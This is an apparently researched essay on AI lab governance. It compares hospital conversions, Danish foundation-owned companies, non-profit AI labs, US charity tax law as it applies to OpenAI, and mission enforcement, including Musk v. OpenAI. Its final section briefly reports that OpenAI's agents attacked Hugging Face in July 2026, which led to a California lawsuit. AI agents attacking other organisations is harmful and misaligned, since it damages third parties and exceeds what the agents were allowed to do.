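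In a study of 5,064 hospitals, 509 converted from non-profit to for-profit between 1991 and 2019. Conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, treat fewer Medicaid patients, employ fewer social workers and perform more of the profitable kinds of surgery. Patients became less satisfied, and nearby non-profits had to take on more emergency visits. The converted hospitals also replaced doctors on their boards with people who had business degrees. They still did not become more profitable overall, because they paid more tax and received less public support.

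Herpfer and colleagues also noticed that the services hospitals cut were ones they had needed to provide to keep their federal tax exemption. So the hospitals may have provided them less from a sense of mission than because a tax break depended on it.

Other studies of conversion are less worrying. *Hospital 'For-Profit' Conversion* describes Harvard research which found that hospitals that converted in the 2000s improved their finances with no change in mortality or the quality of care. Both findings can be true, since a hospital can treat its heart patients just as well after closing its psychiatric ward. Brookings reports that 89 hospitals that converted between 2012 and 2017 lost about 60% of their cash in the first year. The drop was about $15 million where the attorney general reviewed the deal and $38 million where there was no review, though the researchers do not claim that the reviews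 caused the difference.

In *The Impact of Privatization*, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023) estimate that 258 hospital privatizations led to about 920 additional deaths and saved local governments $694 million each year. This fits Duggan's earlier view that the important difference is between public and private hospitals, though the study does not compare charities with companies.

OpenAI's change was less complete than these conversions, because the OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's board. Denmark has a closer match to that arrangement.

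### Companies owned by foundations

Several of Denmark's largest companies belong partly or wholly to industrial foundations. These are non-profits that control a business, usually because its founder gave them the shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk with a little over a quarter of the shares and about three-quarters of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg in a similar way. Such foundations give much of their income to research and other good causes.

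Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has spent decades studying foundations that own companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), which he wrote with colleagues, found that foundations keep their stakes longer than other owners do. The companies they own replace managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. Earlier work by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed about as well financially as others.

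This answers a common objection to OpenAI's structure, that a business can't thrive under a charity. It also gives some support to Anthropic's hope that a company will be able to plan ahead if the people who control it don't need quick profits. As with the AI labs, though, cautious founders may have been more likely to choose the structure. A company also had to be fairly successful before it was worth leaving to a foundation.

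None of this research measures whether the companies' products are safer. A long-term owner has good reason to avoid a scandal that would ruin the firm, but less reason to avoid harm to outsiders that doesn't affect the firm's finances. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has funded a great deal of excellent science while its company sells beer. Danish foundations' official purposes also commonly include the company's prosperity, so decisions that are good for business seldom conflict with the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, say they may one day have to choose between their business and their mission.

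In 2025, Novo Nordisk's foundation won a dispute with the company's board. The company had fallen behind the American drug maker Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted faster change than the board did. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over the company's board. OpenAI's non-profit lost its fight in 2023, but Novo Nordisk's foundation wanted a quicker commercial recovery, so investors and staff didn't have the reason to resist that OpenAI's had. It is still unclear whether a foundation could win if it wanted the company to earn less.

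### Three AI organisations that stayed non-profit

**The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).** Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up this Seattle research institute in 2014, and his fortune paid for much of its early work. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million, about half of it from Nvidia, to a five-year project led by Ai2 to build open models for scientists. The $152 million would have paid for roughly three days of the short-term computing capacity that Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026.

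Ai2's Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, show what a lab can do with a budget of this size. Ai2 trained the larger one on about 1,000 Nvidia chips over 56 days, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. It did not compete with the best commercial models, but Ai2 published the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished model, so that researchers could trace how a behaviour developed. Commercial labs have strong reasons not to publish this material, since it would help their competitors and could give copyright holders evidence for lawsuits.

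**EleutherAI** began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. It became a non-profit research institute in 2023 and has depended on grants and donated computing time. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) names it among the few grassroots projects that developed language models openly from the start, when most developers shared a model only after finishing it. Its products include the Pythia models and the LM Evaluation Harness, software for running standard tests on models.

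EleutherAI no longer tries to match the largest models, but its smaller ones have been useful for safety research. In 2025 its researchers worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to train models from scratch on data that excluded material about biological weapons. The models still performed poorly on the subject after considerable further training on it, and excluding the material did little harm to their general ability. Each model had about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is far fewer than frontier models have. The research did not require a frontier lab, though the result might not hold for much larger models.

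**LawZero.** Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, which is as much as OpenAI was on track to lose every six hours in 2026. LawZero is working on what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true without pursuing goals of its own. It could help restrain companies' agents by predicting whether an action was likely to cause harm. The commercial labs are mostly racing to build more capable agents, so LawZero's research is different from theirs, though it is still unproven.

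LawZero planned to start from open models that other organisations had trained. Bengio said at the launch that he wanted to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI labs to pay for it at frontier scale. In other words, he did not expect $30 million to cover work at that scale.

### Can a pure non-profit afford the frontier?

The three organisations show that a non-profit can do valuable work that companies neglect. But none of them could check how a frontier model behaves without using one that someone else built, and all three rely to some extent on chips, money or models from the industry they offer an alternative to.

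Donations almost certainly can't pay for a frontier lab. The Gates Foundation, one of the richest charities in the world, has a budget of about $9 billion a year, a fifth of OpenAI's expected shortfall for 2026. Hospitals manage without large donations because they have steady income from patients and can borrow against it. A non-profit lab could sell access to its models too, but it must buy computing power years before it knows whether anyone will pay for the result. Lenders dislike that risk, and investors who accept it want a share of the profits, which is largely why OpenAI created its capped-profit company.

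The OpenAI Foundation is a strange exception. Its stake was worth over $180 billion in early 2026, enough on paper to cover losses of $45 billion a year for four years, but the foundation could not sell that many shares without driving down the price. It has this fortune only because OpenAI became a commercial success, so a charity starting today would have no such stake.

Governments could pay instead. Linåker and colleagues describe the BigScience Workshop, in which more than 1,000 people from 66 countries built a language model called BLOOM with subsidised time on a French public supercomputer. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project. BLOOM appeared in 2022 and was about as large as GPT-3, which was by then two years old. A government that wanted a public lab at today's frontier would have to spend tens of billions of dollars a year and keep doing so after the next election. A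 rich country could do this, but the lab would be a government project with its own problems of control rather than an independent charity.

### Which lessons carry over to frontier AI?

The hospital findings about incentives should apply fairly well to AI labs, which are if anything under greater pressure. The average non-profit hospital has revenue of nearly $300 million a year, according to Brookings, so OpenAI's expected shortfall for 2026 equals the annual revenue of about 150 such hospitals. A hospital needs a few million dollars to keep an unprofitable ward open, and its nurses don't own shares that lose value when it spends that money.

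The lesson about specific obligations probably applies to AI labs too. Hospitals behaved better when lawsuits punished upcoding, and possibly when their tax exemption required certain services. Those rules worked because officials could count emergency visits and examine bills. Officials have no equally simple way to count the disasters a lab has avoided.

Hospital research also measures averages, which makes sense when thousands of hospitals each make modest mistakes. An average is much less informative if a single model release could contribute to a pandemic. A mission that made labs 10% more careful would be worth having, but it would not be very reassuring if the remaining risk were still large.

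The most important difference between non-profit hospitals and AI labs is how much one organisation can achieve alone. When a non-profit hospital keeps its psychiatric emergency room open, patients benefit whether or not a nearby hospital closes its own. A lab that holds back a dangerous model protects the public only until another lab releases an equally dangerous one. By that standard, even a lab that behaved like the best non-profit hospital would achieve less, unless its rivals followed its example or the law required them to.

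## Is a commercial AI business compatible with charitable status?

Selling a service doesn't by itself rule out charitable status. A non-profit hospital, for example, can bill every patient who is able to pay and still be a charity for tax purposes. OpenAI's non-profit has been a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code since 2016, whereas Anthropic has never been one. OpenAI's non-profit pays no income tax on what it earns from its charitable work, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income (ProPublica, *Openai Inc*).

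### The basic conditions

The US tax code lists the purposes that qualify, including charity, education, science and testing for public safety. A charity must operate "exclusively" for such purposes, although a minor non-exempt purpose is allowed. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that a single substantial non-exempt purpose disqualifies an organization from exemption, however many exempt purposes it has. The case concerned the Better Business Bureau of Washington, D.C., which claimed to be educational because it warned the public about fraud. The Court found that it also existed to help the city's businesses prosper.

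Two more rules limit who may gain from a charity. The ban on distributing profits to insiders also covers selling them things for less than they are worth. If a charity does this for a founder, the founder owes a penalty tax on the difference and the charity may lose its exemption. The limit on private benefit also covers outsiders. In 1989 the Tax Court refused to exempt a school for political campaign workers. The school taught real skills and enriched no insider, but nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans, so one party got most of the benefit.

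OpenAI had to be careful about both rules when it set up its capped-profit company. In a 2020 filing in California, it reported that the non-profit had contributed "tangible and intangible assets" to the new partnership, in which the non-profit's officers and a minority of its directors held interests. Such a transfer is legal if the charity gets fair value in return, but research that nobody has yet turned into a product is very hard to value.

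### When AI research counts as charitable science

OpenAI applied for tax exemption on 1 September 2016 and had its exemption letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by 3 November, according to its registration papers (OpenAI, 2017). ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* describes OpenAI as a scientific research organisation at the time. OpenAI gave the IRS much the same goal its founders had announced in 2015, and its assets included a $10 million loan from Sam Altman.

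Under Treasury regulations, a scientific charity must do research in the public interest. The research can be basic or applied, but it cannot be the kind of work companies ordinarily do as part of their commercial operations, such as routine product testing. In 1968 the IRS used this rule against an organisation that tested new drugs on patients so that manufacturers could get them approved. The IRS treated the trials as a service to the manufacturers, even though patients benefit from tested drugs.

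OpenAI's work in 2016 was clearly research. A frontier lab today also spends much effort making a chatbot cheaper to run or adapting it for a bank, which is ordinary product development. Safety testing is harder to classify. It is probably the most public-spirited work a lab does, but a lab that tests only its own models before selling them looks rather like a drug company running its own trials.

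A charity can meet the public-interest condition for research by making the results available to everyone on equal terms, doing the work for a government, or aiming it at a public benefit, for example by publishing what it learns. But it fails the condition if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial part of the resulting patents, copyrights, processes or formulae and does not make them available to the public. It can give one company exclusive rights only if there is no other practicable way to put the invention to public use.

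OpenAI's founding certificate seems to have been written with these rules in mind. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes its promise to "seek to open source technology for the public when applicable". The phrase "when applicable" left the founders room to share less later, as they privately expected to. OpenAI published its early research, so the IRS had no obvious reason to refuse it charitable status.

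A charity that ran OpenAI's current business would have more difficulty. Although anyone can buy access to the models, selling access is probably not what the regulation means by making a process available, because a customer who pays for ChatGPT gets the model's answers but cannot inspect the model or build on the methods behind it. OpenAI largely avoided the problem by moving the work into companies that did not have to qualify as charities themselves.

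In *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024), Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who specialises in non-profits, says that a charity may change its plans as long as it reports the changes on its annual tax returns, which OpenAI had done. The application therefore shows what OpenAI expected in 2016 but does not bind the company to those plans permanently.

### A charity that sells like a business

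Courts have developed a test that is not in the tax code, called the commerciality doctrine. They ask whether an organisation behaves so much like a business that making sales must be one of its substantial purposes. In 1991 a federal appeals court considered Living Faith, which ran vegetarian restaurants and health-food shops in line with Seventh-day Adventist teaching. The court accepted that its religious beliefs were sincere, but ruled against it because it competed with ordinary restaurants, used the trade's usual pricing formulas, advertised, and did not plan to seek donations.

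Selling a useful product does not by itself qualify an organization for charitable status. In 1979 the US Tax Court refused tax exemption to a non-profit pharmacy that sold medicines at a discount to elderly and disabled people, because selling medicines is an ordinary business and the pharmacy had made no commitment to supply people who could not pay.

If OpenAI had remained a single charity and sold ChatGPT itself, it would do badly on the factors that decided the case against Living Faith. It would charge the same price as Anthropic for its best model, carry advertising and rely on sales for its income. It would also have trouble denying that it competes with businesses, since OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that it faces "intense competition from for-profit companies who are focused on private gain".

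OpenAI's best reply would be that distributing AI is the charitable purpose. The regulations let a charity run a substantial business if the business furthers its exempt purpose, as when a university charges tuition. In 1984 another appeals court restored the exemption of a religious publisher whose books had begun to sell very well, because success alone did not prove that the publisher's purpose had changed. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, similarly told Fortune (2024) that profit-seeking and a charitable mission "aren't necessarily mutually exclusive", and that even a conflict between them need not be a problem if the mission takes precedence.

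Still, nearly every company thinks its product is good for people. If selling a useful product at the market price were charitable, the discount pharmacy would have won. A lab would have a much better case if it gave its models away to schools and clinics, or charged them less than the models cost to run. A charity selling frontier models on today's commercial terms would probably lose its exemption, though the doctrine is loose enough that a sympathetic judge might disagree. Even if it kept its exemption, it would owe tax on income from unrelated business, which the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 can include advertising in a charity's own medical journal.

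### Why the subsidiary pays tax

Most charities that want to run a large business put it in a separate company. In 1947, supporters of New York University's law school bought the Mueller macaroni company for the school's benefit and claimed that its profits were exempt from tax. In 1950 Congress began taxing such companies, as well as unrelated businesses that charities ran themselves, mainly to stop unfair competition with businesses that paid tax.

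The law now treats a charity and a company it owns as separate taxpayers. If OpenAI Group earned a taxable profit of $100, it would owe $21 in federal tax, like any rival, and could distribute the other $79. With a one-fifth stake, the Foundation would receive about $16 and keep all of it because it is tax-exempt. A wealthy individual with the same stake would owe up to $3.76 and keep about $12. The exemption leaves the Foundation with more money than a taxed shareholder, but it does not let OpenAI Group charge less for its models.

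Even before it had a public benefit corporation, OpenAI had a structure that blocked any unrelated business income from passing up to the charity. Aprill and her colleagues explain that Microsoft invested in a limited liability company that had chosen to pay tax as a corporation. State law therefore let the non-profit manage the company through an agreement, while tax law treated the company as a separate corporation.

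A subsidiary might try to escape tax by paying its charity large sums in deductible rent, interest or royalties. Congress therefore taxes those payments when the charity owns more than half the subsidiary. OpenAI's non-profit reported no such subsidiary and no unrelated business revenue in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. Aprill and colleagues inferred from the same answer in an earlier return that the non-profit owned half of the company or less.

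On the same return, OpenAI listed its video model Sora and the free release of o1-mini, a small reasoning model, among the charity's accomplishments for the year. It said it had achieved these through "its control of the OpenAI for-profit entities". So the charity takes credit for the products as good works, while the tax system treats selling them as another entity's business. This is odd but lawful, and other charities with subsidiaries can do the same. But OpenAI's charity itself had only one employee that year and spent $7.8 million, nearly all of it on grants.

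Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, cautioned in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that these tax forms are poorly suited to capturing what OpenAI does. He thinks whether the product serves humanity matters as much as where the money goes, but the tax rules are much better at tracing the money.

### Charities that share a business with investors

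Partnerships are riskier for a charity than corporations are, because the tax system generally treats a partnership's activities as the partners' own. If investors run the partnership for profit, the charity may be running a business for their benefit. The leading cases again involve hospitals.

In *Redlands Surgical Services* (1999), a non-profit's only activity was co-owning a surgery centre with a for-profit company. Each side chose half of the managing directors, and an affiliate of the company ran the centre under a long-term contract. Nothing required the partnership to put charity before profit. The Tax Court concluded that the non-profit had given up effective control and refused it tax exemption.

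St. David's, a hospital group in Austin, Texas, put all its hospitals into a partnership with the for-profit chain HCA. Here too, each side chose half of the board and HCA managed the hospitals, but the agreement required the hospitals to serve the community. In 2003 an appeals court said that if a charity keeps control, courts should presume that the partnership's work will "primarily further exempt purpose". The court sent the case back for trial because the facts about control were in dispute, and a jury sided with St. David's in 2004.

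| | Redlands | St. David's | OpenAI before October 2025 | OpenAI since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's power over the governing board | Chose half | Chose half | Its own board was in charge | Appoints all the directors |
| Did the business have to put charity first? | No | It had to serve the community | Yes | Only on safety and security |
| Tax result | Exemption refused | Exemption upheld | Exempt | Exempt |

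Before October 2025, OpenAI had a much better case on paper than either hospital group. Its non-profit controlled the partnership through a wholly owned company. The partnership agreement gave exempt purposes priority over the other partners' profits, and the operating company warned investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". Aprill and her colleagues say that OpenAI even followed parts of an IRS ruling on joint ventures that did not apply to it.

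The Redlands court, however, cared about who actually had control. After Altman's dismissal and return in 2023, Aprill and her colleagues concluded that he seemed to have become so powerful that "he was in charge and not the board". An IRS lawyer could have used the episode to argue that the non-profit had lost control in practice. OpenAI could have answered that a charity's board may change its mind, and that neither Microsoft nor the other investors had the right to choose directors.

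The recapitalisation made these cases less relevant, because OpenAI Group is a corporation and the Foundation holds shares in it. If it were a partnership, the new terms would be harder to defend. The Foundation's power to appoint every director would help the defence, but the mission's narrower priority would hurt it. Jill Horwitz told Beaty in 2024 that the charitable purpose must always win when a charity and a for-profit in a joint venture conflict, and OpenAI Group no longer fully promises that.

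This probably doesn't threaten the Foundation's exemption, since charities often own shares in ordinary companies, but it does mean that federal tax law now gives OpenAI Group less reason to put the mission first. The IRS never policed the mission closely anyway. According to Aprill and her colleagues, federal tax law generally requires a charity to have some valid exempt purpose and puts little weight on whether it is the original one, so most of the supervision falls to the states.

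### Public charity or private foundation?

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation for tax purposes. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity after the recapitalisation. The classification matters because Congress imposes stricter rules on private foundations, which usually depend on one family or company for their money.

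One of those rules limits the combined holdings of a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting shares in most cases. The rule normally measures voting power by the right to elect directors. The OpenAI Foundation owns only about a fifth of OpenAI Group but elects all of its directors, so a private foundation in its position would exceed the limit and have to give up most of that power or pay heavy taxes. In 2018 Congress passed an exception for foundations that own the whole of a business, with the food company Newman's Own in mind, but it would not help OpenAI.

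Private foundations must also spend about 5% of their investment assets each year, but the Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that this rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation. If it did, and all of the foundation's shares counted, the foundation would have to spend more than $8 billion a year, based on the $167 billion it held at the end of 2025. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP News. Since a 1964 ruling, the IRS has expected public charities to do charitable work in proportion to their resources, but it has never set a percentage.

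The Foundation's status rests partly on surprisingly small sums. To pass the usual test, a public charity must get at least a third of its support from the public over five years. OpenAI's non-profit reported 86.75% for 2020 to 2024, but its total support was only $8.9 million, and contributions in 2024 were just $4,433. Its enormous stake in the company was not counted, because the test includes dividends and interest but excludes gains on shares.

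The public's share of the Foundation's support could soon fall below a third. If the Foundation received no new gifts, about $15 million of dividends and interest over five years would be enough to cause this. A dividend of roughly 0.01% on its shares would produce that much, as would a few months' interest on the money it needs for its grants. A charity that falls below a third can still qualify as a public charity with 10% if its other circumstances show that it serves the public, and it may have other routes. Even so, the Foundation has a tax reason to prefer selling shares to receiving dividends.

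### Did the exemption give OpenAI an unfair advantage?

In *Don’t let the OpenAI soap opera hide the precedent* (2026), the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI argues that charity law will become a "tax-advantaged staging ground" if founders can turn a charity into a company once its work becomes valuable. He has some standing to complain, since his own institute has remained a non-profit. He worries about both the tax money and the precedent, and the precedent is the more serious concern.

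Donations to OpenAI cost the federal government a modest amount in lost tax. OpenAI's tax returns list gross receipts of $13.8 million for 2016, $33.2 million for 2017 and $31.9 million for 2019. If donors also covered all of the $51 million it spent in 2018, it took in about $130 million over those four years. Even if every dollar came from people in the highest tax bracket who gave shares that had cost them nothing, the gifts would have saved them about $82 million in federal tax. The real figure was probably much lower.

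The donors received this benefit directly, and OpenAI gained only because the deduction made them more willing to give. Its own exemption from income tax was worth little in those years, because it spent most of what it received. A start-up would not have paid tax on its investors' money either. Nearly all the help came before OpenAI had a product that competed with anyone's. Since 2019 its business has been subject to the same tax on profits as its rivals, though it loses billions of dollars a year and so has little profit to tax.

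Charitable status may have helped OpenAI more by attracting researchers who would not have joined another technology company and by making outsiders more willing to trust it, though nobody can put a price on these benefits. Competitors could most fairly complain about them, because OpenAI kept the staff and the reputation when it took on investors.

A founder who wanted to save tax would be foolish to follow OpenAI's precedent. A charity's assets must stay in the charitable sector, so a business that takes them out generally has to pay a charity their fair market value. Donors also do badly, since someone who gave OpenAI $20 million in cash got a deduction worth about $8 million and no claim on its later profits. Finfrock, a lawyer who teaches social enterprise law, calls the decision to make OpenAI a public charity "perhaps regretful".

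The precedent is more worrying if the charity is paid too little, because the new owners then keep something that donors and taxpayers helped pay for, and other founders have a reason to try the same thing. Outsiders cannot rule out from the public figures that OpenAI's charity was underpaid.

The tax breaks now available to the founders are worth far more than those early deductions. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that founders who give away shares after a stock-market listing can deduct the full market value from their income and avoid tax on the gain. A founder who gave $1 billion of shares that cost her almost nothing would avoid about $238 million in federal tax on the gain, and could save perhaps $350 million more in income tax if she had enough income to use the whole deduction. Anthropic's founders can claim this benefit as easily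 as OpenAI's, although Anthropic has never been a charity.

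## Who can enforce a lab's mission?

The IRS can tax a charity or end its exemption, but it does little to hold the charity to its original mission. A judge can enforce the mission if someone with standing, the legal right to sue over the matter, brings a case. Hardly anyone has standing to enforce OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting everyone.

### Why humanity cannot sue

If a trustee misuses money a woman left to her two children, the children can take him to court. But a charity's beneficiaries are usually a large and shifting group, and courts have generally refused to let one of them sue on behalf of the rest. Otherwise a charity could spend most of its donations on lawyers and face contradictory orders from different judges.

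A non-profit's beneficiaries rely on the state attorney general to sue for them. The Delaware Department of Justice says that Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware non-profits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Only about a million people live in Delaware, and no one outside the state has a say in whether she keeps her job.

California also has authority because the OpenAI Foundation operates there. In his agreement with OpenAI, the state's Attorney General cites a law that makes him primarily responsible for supervising charitable assets, even when the charity was incorporated elsewhere.

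Other people can only ask these officials to act. Civic groups did so in *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust*, which argued that OpenAI had failed to keep its assets for their charitable purpose. In May 2025, OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that such claims had no legal basis and echoed those of its competitors. A year later, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with the company.

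Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission in this way. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries who could sue. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in 2023 that the company, or a large enough group of long-standing shareholders, could enforce the Trust's terms. If the trustees neglected humanity's interests, the parties best placed to sue them would be the company they supervise and its investors.

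### Directors and donors

A charity's own directors have a better chance of being allowed to sue. In 1964 California's Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue the others, who wanted to turn a school of osteopathy into an ordinary medical school. Trustees are few and know the charity well, so the court saw little risk of frivolous lawsuits. By that reasoning, Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano could sue if the rest of the Foundation's board let the company neglect safety.

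Delaware courts may be less willing to let directors sue. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to let a director of an ordinary company sue on the company's behalf, partly because the shareholders could do so. The Foundation has no shareholders, so a Delaware judge might let its directors sue. Lawyers also disagree about which state's law governs OpenAI's non-profit, a dispute that OpenAI mentioned in its letter to Bonta but did not try to settle.

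Donors usually can't sue a charity over how it uses their money. A donor to an animal shelter, for example, can't sue if the shelter later favors cats over dogs. Courts make an exception for donors with a special interest, such as one who created a charitable trust for a particular purpose by attaching binding conditions to the gift. Elon Musk said he had done this when he gave money to OpenAI.

### Shareholders with enough stock

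Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the mission, but section 367 of Delaware's corporate law requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

Two per cent of a listed PBC worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price, is $30 billion, so the lower threshold of $2 million applies. That is about 0.00013% of the company, or 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price, and 200 people with $10,000 each could reach it together. OpenAI was still unlisted in November 2026, so plaintiffs would need the full 2%. At its March valuation of $852 billion, that is $17 billion of stock, which only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other very large investors could put together.

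Listing a company's shares therefore makes it far easier for shareholders to sue, without making their case easier to win. Plaintiffs must generally have owned their shares when the board made its decision, so an activist generally cannot buy stock after a reckless release and sue over it. Plaintiffs must also overcome the safe harbour under which MPower's shareholders lost.

If the plaintiffs succeeded, a judge could order the board to decide again with proper information, or block a transaction in the meantime. The judge could not order the directors to put safety first, because the statute doesn't rank the interests they must balance. Any damages would normally go to the company, and most charters shield directors from paying them for honest mistakes. Lawyers who bring shareholder suits usually work for a share of the money they recover, so few would take a case that produces only a better-informed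 board.

OpenAI's shareholders might have a stronger case on safety, where the company's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission. A director who released a dangerous model to please investors would have broken that rule and could not defend the decision as a balancing of competing interests. No one has tested this in court, and it is unclear whether the 2% threshold would apply, since section 367 covers suits over the balancing duty.

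Shareholders can also demand to see some of the board's records, which could be useful even if they never sue. But most of them want the share price to rise, and they are at least as likely to complain about a lab showing too much caution as too little.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit is the only case about OpenAI's mission to have reached a trial. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and sued again in federal court on 5 August. In the federal complaint, Musk (2024) made 15 claims, including false advertising and unfair competition. The jury considered two against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. One was breach of charitable trust, which means using money given for a charitable purpose for something else. The other was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a gain that the law says should be given back. Musk also accused Microsoft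 of helping with the breach.

Musk's early filings put his donations to OpenAI at roughly $44 million, but the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) gives $38 million, as do other reports of the trial. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he asked the court to award about $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* adds that he wanted Altman off the board. Musk's damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the $38 million figure.

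Musk also tried to bring California into the case by naming Bonta as a party. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him, partly because the US Constitution limits suits against states in federal court, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to pause the restructuring while the case awaited trial. OpenAI completed it that October, six months before a jury heard evidence.

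#### The evidence about the mission

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that "you can't steal a charity". The non-profit still owned about a quarter of the business, but he compared the arrangement to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. He confronted Brockman with his old journal, in which Brockman had written that excluding Musk and turning to a for-profit would be "morally bankrupt". He also spent hours on Altman's 2023 dismissal, which he said cast doubt on Altman's honesty and commitment to the mission.

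The journal shows that Brockman had doubts about how the founders were treating Musk, but it offers less evidence about whether OpenAI later abandoned the public. The law professor David Schizer addressed that question more directly in his testimony by explaining how investors' rising claims reduced what would be left for the non-profit.

Altman and Brockman blamed the split on Musk's demand for control and said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. If Musk was willing to accept a for-profit in 2017, it is harder to believe that the terms of his donations ruled one out. But much of OpenAI's defence was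 about Musk, and even if he is a hypocrite, he could still be right that the charity has strayed from its mission.

#### A verdict about dates

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge was hearing evidence on remedies when they reached their verdict.

According to the International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off date was August 2021 for Musk's first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, which was against Microsoft. Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. (The 2023 agreement kept the caps but let them rise.) OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit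 in 2019.

The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding. She adopted it and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Before the trial, she had twice refused to dismiss the case on these grounds because the two sides disputed the facts.

The Decoder notes that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, or even whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, was wrong to claim that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Musk was also wrong to write that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

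Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* describes what the appeal leaves open, but no ruling seems to have been publicly reported by late November. His chances look poor, because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Even if he wins, he would probably get only another trial.

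It is odd that the public's only trial over the mission depended on when one donor should have noticed a problem, although there are good reasons to stop a donor from waiting until his rival is rich before he sues. The attorneys general can still bring their own claims, and California law gives Bonta ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets.

### What the attorneys general can do now

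An attorney general can ask a judge to remove a charity's directors, recover misused assets or order the charity to follow its purpose. The 2025 agreement with OpenAI also gives California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, regular meetings and advance notice of major changes. He has a contract with the OpenAI Foundation that he can enforce in San Francisco's Superior Court and that neither side can end alone. He can therefore sue over a broken condition without first proving that OpenAI abandoned its entire mission.

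Bonta's decision not to oppose the recapitalisation also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out no important facts. If evidence from Musk's trial showed that OpenAI had given him inaccurate information or left out important facts, he could argue that he was free to challenge the deal. But a judge might hesitate to undo it, because OpenAI has since raised $122 billion from investors who relied on the deal.

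Jennings had somewhat better information about the price than Bonta did, judging by his agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice says she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the transaction. Its announcement gives no valuation, so the public still has to take her word that the non-profit received enough.

Both officials also have reasons to go easy on OpenAI. Bonta's agreement begins with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue. The Los Angeles Times reports that investment in AI has helped turn California's budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus, which few politicians would want to endanger. Bonta nonetheless sued the company a year after signing the agreement.

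### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July 2026. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over information, at the end of that month. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

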